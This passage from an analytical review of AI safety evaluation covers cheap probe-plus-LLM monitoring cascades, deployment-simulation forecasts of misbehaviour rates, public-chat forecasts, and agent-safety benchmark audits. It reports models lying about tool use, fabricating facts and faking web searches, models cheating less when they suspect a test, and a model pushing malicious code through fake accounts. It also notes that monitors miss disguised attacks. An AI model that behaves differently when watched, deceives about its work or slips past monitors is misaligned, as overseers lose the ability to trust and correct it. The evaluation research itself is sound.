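| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99% | 48% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two larger language models at less than 1/10,000 of their cost. The researchers then combined it with Flash, passing requests with a very low probe score, flagging those with a very high one, and leaving the rest for Flash to decide. When Flash handled 8% of the requests, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. The researchers also report that such a combination can beat Flash at about 1/50 of its cost.

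The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the combinations, so the study is better evidence for the savings than for the improvement in accuracy. Beyond a certain point, spending more on requests to the language model raised the error. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of cost.

Including very long prompts in a probe's training data made training 22 times as expensive and gave an error of 2.38%. A probe design found by automated search reached 2.53% when trained on short prompts only. Given the error bars, that difference is a poor reason to train on very long prompts.

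The main risk of a two-stage system is that the second stage never checks an attack the first stage confidently passes. The selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. If those attacks get very low probe scores, adding Flash won't recover them. A team should check how many bad cases fall below the lower cut-off, especially those meant to avoid detection.

### Knowing in advance when to buy a signal

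Staged use depends on the cheap evidence to indicate where the costly signal will help. A signal can improve decisions on average even when the cheap evidence can't indicate this. If a costly monitor helps equally on every transcript, the team can only choose between running it on all of them, a random share or none. Conversely, a monitor that helps on half of the transcripts and does equal harm on the other half has an average benefit of zero, but it is valuable if the team can tell the halves apart beforehand.

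Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, studied this problem in recommendation systems, where the costly signal was a language model's guess about what each user wanted. They measured how much better it was to spend a fixed budget on users chosen by cheap information, such as the length of their history, than on users chosen at random.

The study did not establish any advantage over random choice in its first groups, 1,263 news readers and 650 Amazon customers. One cluster of news readers seemed to benefit by 0.0097 on the study's measure of ranking quality, based on the same data used to find the cluster. On independent data the benefit was −0.0002, so a team that had based its purchasing rule on this cluster would have gained nothing.

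In a later group of 4,954 news readers, six of eight selection rules beat random choice. Under one rule, calling the language model for about 30% of users kept roughly 72% of the benefit of calling it for everyone. The larger sample may explain the change, but the users and the measure of benefit also differed. In a final test, Yuan and colleagues fixed their choice of users before scoring any outcomes. Selection beat random choice in all four comparisons, but only two showed a gain clearly larger than the minimum they considered useful.

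These results aren't safety data, but the same comparison with random choice applies to safety evaluations. If the Gemini system had sent a random 8% of requests to Flash, its error would have been about 2.6%, only slightly below the probe's error. The system's actual error was lower than Flash's 2.04%, so the probe's score seems to identify the requests where Flash helps. Before building a two-stage system, another team can test whether its first signal identifies the transcripts where the second helps by running both on a sample, whatever the first signal's score.

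A team that wants to estimate a rate doesn't need to know where the costly measurement will help, because it should take that measurement on a random sample anyway. Cheap signals can then make the estimate more precise. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, collect cheap signals, such as an automated judge's scores, for every item and reliable labels for a few. If the labeled items have unusually high judge scores compared with the rest, the method adjusts the estimate accordingly. In theory, this is worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by:

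1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

Here π is the share of items with reliable labels, and R² measures how well the signals predict those labels. With labels on 5% of items and an R² of 0.5, the factor is 1.9. Zhang and colleagues measured efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

The savings will probably be much smaller for rare misbehavior. The monitor in the earlier example catches 70 of 100 bad transcripts with a 1% false positive rate, yet its flags account for only about 4.5% of the variation in which transcripts are bad. With labels on 5% of the transcripts, using those flags would help only about as much as adding 4% more labels.

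## Tests of behavioral evaluations against deployment records

The most direct evidence on whether a pre-release test can forecast behavior in real use comes from Williams and colleagues, who could check their forecasts against ChatGPT's logs because they work at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, was clearly informative about how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. It is much less clear that the method was more informative than the misbehavior rates OpenAI already had for GPT-5.2.

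### How deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with the new model. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has listed yet. For each behavior on the final list, the researchers settle on a grader prompt and use the measured share of bad replies as their forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

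Each simulation covers a single reply, so it can't capture how users adapt to the new model over a conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three models before it. Of the 20 behaviors, 11 are kinds of unsafe content, such as hate or bad advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

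### Results against the two baselines

The first baseline was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test of real prompts that had caused misbehavior. It covers nine of the content categories. The researchers converted its scores into rates by fitting a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the three earlier models' scores and production rates. The second baseline used GPT-5.2's production rates as the predictions for all 20 behaviors.

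Deployment simulation was more accurate than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047, after the corrections described earlier). It was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error on the study's likelihood score was no lower (p = 0.66). The original forecasts, made before the release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

The simulation's win over Challenging Prompts is mainly evidence that hard prompts are bad at forecasting rates, which they were not designed to do. Three categories account for 97% of the simulation's net advantage, and in two of them GPT-5.4's failure rate on Challenging Prompts was 0.0%. For one of those two, non-violent wrongdoing, the fitted line converted that score into a forecast of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4. On the same nine categories, using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast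 for GPT-5.4 would have given about 95% of the simulation's improvement over Challenging Prompts.

The comparison with the previous rates depends heavily on a few common behaviors. The table uses rates from Williams and colleagues, expressed per 100,000 replies. The last column is the simulation's log loss minus the previous rate's, in nats per 10,000 replies, so a negative number means the simulation predicted better.

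| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −9.7 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −0.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +1.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +5.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +10.0 |
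| All 20 behaviors | | | | +6.5 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A team with only the old rates would have had no warning. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. The simulation's advantage over the old rates on lying about tools and its disadvantage on fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

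### Why a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with no gain

Much of the 0.91 correlation between forecast and outcome comes from stable differences between categories, which the old rates also capture. Across all 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at 0.88 on a logarithmic scale, and GPT-5.2's rates correlate at 0.87.

The typical error is also similar. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. Using the old rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a median error of about 1.5-fold.

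However, the study tested whether the simulation can replace GPT-5.2's rates, not what it adds to them. The published figures allow a rough test of what it adds. A regression on the logarithms of the 20 rates has an R² of 0.76 with GPT-5.2's rates alone and 0.80 with the simulation added (p ≈ 0.08). But when each category is predicted by equations fitted to the other 19, adding the simulation increases the total squared error by about a fifth. This increase is due to one category, calculator hacking. Over the other 19 categories, the combined forecast has about a quarter less squared error than GPT-5.2's rates alone.

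This is weak evidence for the simulation, since it rests on 20 categories from one release and leaving out the worst miss favors the simulation. It still suggests that a team with both sources should combine them, especially if it can find out in advance which behaviors the simulation handles badly.

### The 92% figure

In OpenAI's most prominent result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

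These percentages cover only the 13 of 27 combinations of content category and release in which the production rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts baseline 16 times. Three of the baseline's errors are for extremism, where it scored zero for every model and so predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong. In the 24 cases where the baseline predicted a direction, the simulation was right 17 times and the baseline 16.

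Before a release, a team can see which forecasts have changed at least 1.5-fold, but not which actual rates will. By the published (rounded) figures, the simulated rate changed that much in 12 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of them (83%). Challenging Prompts scores changed that much in 17 cases, and the direction was right in 13 (76%). Selecting cases by the change in the forecast instead of the change in the actual rate reduces the simulation's advantage from 38 percentage points to 7.

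Even the 92% may not be hard to match. A simple rule is to predict that each rate will reverse its last change, as rates often do when part of the change was a temporary fluctuation. This rule can be applied to the last two releases, which had eight large changes in the content categories. The rule and the simulation each get seven right. Eight cases are too few to recommend the rule, and such rules are easy to find in hindsight, but a future study should include it as a baseline.

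OpenAI justifies the restriction by arguing that large changes are the most important to estimate correctly. This is reasonable, since a release decision is unlikely to depend on whether a rate rises from 11.4 to 13.7 per 100,000. A method that does best when behavior changes a lot could be valuable even if its average error is unremarkable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes and in only 3 of the 9 others.

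Selecting categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold favors the simulation, because the baseline forecasts no change and is therefore wrong by at least that factor in each of them. The baseline is harder to beat in the remaining categories.

A fairer test is to fix a warning rule and count the increases it correctly predicts. Seven of the 20 rates rose about 1.5-fold or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A rule that issued a warning whenever the forecast was at least 1.5 times GPT-5.2's production rate would have produced only one, for lying about tools. That warning would have been correct, but the rule would have missed the other six increases. Comparing the forecasts with GPT-5.2's simulated rates works better, because some of the simulation's errors affect both rates and cancel out. This comparison would have added correct warnings for hate and extremism.

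### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches mentioned earlier. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was released, then had it regenerate replies to its own users' conversations in the simulated setting. Any gap between those replies and the real ones must come from the setting, since the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing how GPT-5.4 replies to old and new conversations in the simulated setting isolates the effect of the conversations.

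The setting caused most of the biggest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the live product's software, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. But the 2.5-fold figure was calculated afterward, and only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix worked.

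Until then, an occasional 21-fold error also makes the accurate forecasts less useful. As OpenAI acknowledges, a team has to wonder whether a large predicted increase is real or an artifact of the simulation. The forecast for lying about tools was right, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

Changes in users' conversations probably still matter. The study drew its conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think using only the most recent ones might have been better. They also caution that their results don't show the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

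The simulation can also find misbehavior that no one has thought to look for, which the accuracy figures don't measure. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run in retrospect, would have found it before release. But this evidence comes from a single, fairly common behavior that the team already knew about. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing.

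Simulation is hardest for agents, because an agent's behavior depends on the files, websites and programs it is using. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

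A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's rates in this setting also roughly matched its real ones. Both results support the simulation's realism. The study includes a forecast for the next model, GPT-5.5, but no later rates to compare it with, so it does not test whether the method predicts agents' behavior better than old rates do.

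### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors who can't replay ChatGPT's private logs can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older models in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of the evaluated behaviors in those replies with the rates in production.

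The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations (p = 0.00014). Private data therefore reduced the error, though perhaps by less than might be expected given that WildChat is two to three years out of date. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

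Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The WildChat rates correlated 0.65 with production rates. This includes the stable differences between categories, so it is weak evidence that WildChat can tell models apart. A better indication is that when they ranked the five models separately within each category, the WildChat ranking had an average correlation of 0.57 with the production ranking. That is a moderately good result for a comparison in which category differences can't help, but all five models came from one company. (WildChat rankings of models from several companies also agree with those from Petri, a synthetic audit.)

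WildChat forecasts were much worse for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work. Measured as ratios, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. The forecasts were also significantly worse on a likelihood-based score, which is less sensitive to a few extreme cases than an average of ratios. This is probably because WildChat has few conversations of the kind in which these behaviors arise. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

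How much WildChat adds depends on who is using it. OpenAI gains little because it has better data. An auditor with no production rates has a much weaker baseline, so even a forecast with a 2.44-fold error may be a considerable improvement. When a company publishes its rates, as OpenAI did in this study, the auditor's baseline becomes stronger. For the next GPT model, an auditor could start from the GPT-5.4 figures, and a WildChat forecast would add value only if it improved on those.

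### The value of visible reasoning to graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers can read this text in full while outsiders usually can't. Seeing the reasoning should help a grader most with detecting dishonesty. For example, the study defines a fabricated fact as a claim the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

Williams and colleagues graded the WildChat replies with and without the reasoning to measure its benefit. For the dishonesty categories, the average error was 2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll used more models and found errors of 3.6-fold with the reasoning and 4.0-fold without it.

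Visible reasoning may still be useful, because a test with only a handful of categories could easily miss a useful gain. The average also hides large differences between categories. For concealed uncertainty, removing the reasoning made the error about three times as large. An auditor who can see only replies could reasonably evaluate most of these categories and leave out concealed uncertainty.

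The benefit may also change as models do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, a grader that relies on this text will find fewer fabricated facts even if the model fabricates as many as before. The forecast and the measured outcome would then both be too low, but they would still agree because both use the same grader.

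### Evaluation awareness

Behavioral tests can also fail to predict behavior in deployment because models recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This recognition makes forecasts less accurate only when it changes how models behave, and it does more harm when it changes some models' behavior more than others'.

Suppose two models each cheat on 40% of tasks when they don't suspect a test and on 10% when they do. The older model suspects a test in 20% of evaluation runs, so its measured cheating rate is 34%. The newer one suspects a test in 90% of runs, so its measured rate is 13%. The newer model looks far more honest, but both cheat on 40% of tasks in deployment, where neither suspects a test. If both had suspected a test equally often during evaluation, the measured rates would still have been lower than in deployment, but they would have correctly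 shown that the models cheat equally often.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. First, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. Second, monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, monitors searched for any reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading it.

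| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

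The simulation looks about as much like a test as real traffic does. Ordinary tests are almost always recognizable, often from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

The first column overstates the problem, however, because the copy was asked to look for a test. AIME problems are obviously exam questions, yet GPT-5.2 rarely thought about oversight while solving them, and there is little reason to think that recognizing an exam changes how well it does mathematics. The last two columns are more relevant to validity, but they vary a lot between tests. Nearly all of the 26.8% for scheming comes from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the monitor found no such statements.

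The slightly lower rates of suspicion in the simulation may reflect a lack of realism. A reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests that failed tool calls and other surprises make a model suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation. A simulation with fewer such surprises than real use would therefore produce less suspicion.

The study gives good evidence that one hard-prompt test, Challenging Prompts, forecasts rates badly, but it doesn't show that evaluation awareness is the reason. Those prompts come from real conversations too, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. There is also good evidence that models can recognize ordinary tests, but the study didn't include the tests in the table among its baselines.

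More direct evidence comes from changing what a model is told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a difference this large between consecutive versions would make a comparison of their test scores misleading.

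Evaluation awareness is also rising quickly, though not at the same pace everywhere. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't measure how often the model then behaved differently.

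Developers rarely publish an estimate of that difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a forecaster can't correct the audit's results and can only trust them less.

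The same gap makes it hard to interpret improvements. During an AISI test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer, and newer Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The better scores should carry over to deployment if they came from training, but may not if they came from awareness. Running the newer models on matched tasks with and without signs of a test would help separate the two explanations, and rates of such behavior in real use would be a stronger check.

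## What safety benchmarks add to capability scores

Few researchers outside the large AI companies have deployment records to check a test against. Most studies of safety benchmarks therefore examine only whether the scores contain any information that capability benchmarks don't provide.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked what a wide range of safety benchmarks add to capability scores. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores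 and their scores on each safety benchmark, where higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
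| Three jailbreak tests | Resists jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. GPQA is on the list because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two years later, *Safety, or Just Capability?* used it to measure capability.

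A safety score can correlate with capability and still be useful. More capable models may really be more truthful, and a benchmark that reflects this isn't wrong. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they were mainly asking which problems safety researchers should work on, and they advise against working on problems that will go away anyway as models get larger.

For a forecaster, a safety benchmark's value depends on its incremental validity, meaning how much it improves predictions made from capability scores alone. The correlation between the two scores doesn't determine this. Suppose capability correlates 0.40 with some outcome, and a truthfulness benchmark correlates 0.80 with capability. If the benchmark correlates 0.32 with the outcome, it adds no predictive value. If it correlates 0.50, it raises R² from 0.16 to 0.25, a considerable gain despite its high correlation with capability.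 The safetywashing study can't distinguish these cases because it has no outcome data.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is useful either, since random numbers would also have one, as Ren and colleagues point out. For forecasting, a strong negative correlation makes a benchmark as redundant as a strong positive one does. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because a developer can't raise the score by making a model more capable, but a forecaster could get nearly the same ranking by reversing the capability ranking.

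Some benchmarks in the study are good for comparing safety methods on one model, where capability stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will use them only this way. They cite part of the bias benchmark BBQ that its creators included to check comprehension. Google DeepMind reported scores on that part as a safety measure, although they correlate 0.77 with capability.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

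*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit, went further by comparing safety scores with outcomes, although those outcomes were also test results. It covered four benchmarks and up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, models judge records of agents' actions, and in AgentHarm they are given harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main findings concern the other three benchmarks.

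Those three rank the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score, but on R-Judge it correctly passed only 4% of the safe records, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well partly because it fails at the tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) had already found no agreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. The result was 0.10. Benchmarks of different behaviors needn't agree, but a developer choosing a model can't substitute one of these scores for another.

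The first row of the table shows how the audit's baseline, MMLU and GPQA combined, correlates with each outcome. The other rows show partial correlations after adjusting for that baseline.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests (unadjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (share of safe records passed) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
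| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Task success here means completing customer-service tasks for a fictional retailer. It isn't a safety outcome, but the audit included it to test whether the safety scores partly measure skill as an agent. None of the safety scores had a detectable association with task success after the adjustment, which would count in the safety benchmarks' favor if the result were firm.

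The result is tentative because the study could reliably detect only very strong relationships. With 18 models, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.40. A partial correlation of 0.40 would still matter. The knowledge tests leave 64% of the variation in task success unexplained, and a score with that partial correlation would explain 16% of the remainder, raising R² by about 0.10.

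The same applies to blackmail and leaks, where the adjusted correlations are all positive but none is significant. R-Judge's 0.37 also depends on the scoring method, and falls to 0.04 with balanced accuracy.

The only clear association is between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.72, but some agreement is expected because both test harmful compliance. Seven language models that saw only neutral descriptions of the tests all put both in the category of blocking harm. Adjusting for knowledge also sets a low bar, because knowledge correlates only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, so the baseline in this column could hardly predict anything. Another test of whether models refuse harmful requests, one that is cheaper to run, would be a harder and more useful comparison.

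The size of the association is uncertain too. Resampling the developers gives an interval for the correlation from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and the interval would extend below zero.

The audit also includes a finding that disappeared as more models were added. Across the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing safe behavior were also more willing to do harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so chance alone could explain the early result. The 18-model correlation is also imprecise, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

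The table's correlation of −0.44 suggests that more knowledgeable models are more likely to blackmail or leak, but it similarly shrank to −0.16 when the audit added 19 newer models. Among those 19 alone, the correlation was +0.07.

The differences between developers deserve more attention than the audit gives them. After adjustment for knowledge scores, a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Chance will have inflated these figures, because there were only a few models per developer. But a model's developer is easy to look up, so future studies should include it in the baseline.

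### Item-response analyses

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams such as the GRE, looks at individual questions instead of total scores. In its most common form, the chance that a model passes a question is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models with ability above b from those below. "Ability" can be any trait the questions measure, including a tendency to refuse.

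*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two senior authors from AISI, applied this model to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions. It estimated each language model's ability on each benchmark, then used the 134 with complete data to look for a smaller number of factors behind these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%.

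Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the three scores would count strictness twice and then partly cancel it. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to the first. The third, contextual harm, correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

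The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because it rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks in the study scored by string matching. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, much like HarmBench, so one might have expected it to belong with the first group. The truthfulness factor may also partly reflect capability, since TruthfulQA tracked capability closely in the safetywashing study. This study included no capability benchmarks that could check this.

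*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzed 100 open-weight models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Without labels separating the two kinds of benchmark, its method recovered two dimensions that match general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlate 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension. WMDP scores correlate −0.89 with the reasoning dimension, close to what Ren and colleagues found by a different method.

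HarmBench correlates 0.90 with the safety dimension and only 0.32 with reasoning, and most of the jailbreak benchmarks show a similar pattern. These correlations suggest that refusal benchmarks measure something other than general ability, and they are better evidence for this than the small audit could give. The evidence is partly circular because the safety dimension comes from the same benchmarks, and Ai2 notes that a different selection of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All the models in Ai2's analysis date from March 2025 or earlier.

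Even a benchmark that belongs mostly to one factor can mix several behaviors. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined how 81 models answered HarmBench. They predicted held-out answers better with separate abilities for plain harmful requests, requests with added context and copyright questions than with any single ability (a log loss of 0.258 against 0.322). The copyright questions, a quarter of the total, differed most from the other two groups. They suggest that a model's answers to these questions depend mostly on which texts it has memorized. Leaving the copyright questions out would probably improve forecasts of whether a model will help with dangerous requests.

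These methods also let tests use fewer questions. In an adaptive test, each question depends on the model's previous answers. A question provides information in proportion to a² × P × (1 − P), where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones and P is the model's chance of passing. The most informative questions therefore have a high a and a P of 50%. A question with a 95% chance of a pass provides about a fifth as much information as one with the same a and a 50% chance.

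In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, at 97–99% lower cost than running the full benchmark. The error was 18–34% lower than with ten random questions. But at 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks, so a team that can run that many may not need the adaptive method.

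The estimates behind such tests can be unstable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from data on human test-takers, who usually number in the thousands. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding statistical constraints raised that share to 68%.

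### Redundant tests and deployment

If two tests share a factor, a team that has run one gains little from the other. Suppose HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each correlated 0.30 with harmful replies in deployment. Because they correlate 0.89 with each other, using both instead of one would raise R² only from 0.090 to 0.095. The team could drop one and spend the money on a test of something else or on measuring outcomes.

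The 0.30 is invented, however, and the item-response studies can't replace it with a real figure, because redundancy only describes how tests relate to each other. If ten benchmarks rank models identically, those rankings all predict what happens in deployment equally well, but their agreement doesn't show how well that is.

Two tests that correlate at 0.89 can still differ widely in how well they predict an outcome. If one correlates 0.30 with the outcome, the other could correlate anywhere from −0.17 to 0.70 with it. The extremes are unlikely, but they show why a team can't validate a new test just by comparing it with an old one, especially when nobody has validated the old one either.

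Short versions of a benchmark have the same problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a full benchmark with fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. The questions that best reproduce a HarmBench score also may not be the ones that best forecast harmful replies to real users. A company with production records could choose questions by how well they forecast those replies.

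### Ordinary chats and staged emergencies

Sheahan and Carroll found the most striking agreement between two safety tests. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 as a judge to flag any reply that was misaligned in any way. They then compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes audits like Petri's, in which an AI auditor receives a scenario and tries to make the model being tested misbehave. In one example, the model faces shutdown unless humans come to harm. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

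Eleven models had both WildChat and Petri scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs, even though WildChat used old, mostly short chats and Petri used staged emergencies. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri data from release dates. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the WildChat ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias.

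They offer two explanations and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a broad safety trait that also governs what models do when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, so that both tests measure general quality. WildChat's poor forecasts of agentic misbehavior, described earlier, are some reason to doubt the first explanation, though forecasting a rate is harder than ranking models.

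Release date could also contribute to the correlation, since Leike reports that models from several companies became more aligned during 2025. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because even if release date correlated 0.90 with both rankings, their partial correlation controlling for date would still be 0.86. But the comparison should have included release date as a baseline, since doing so requires no extra testing.

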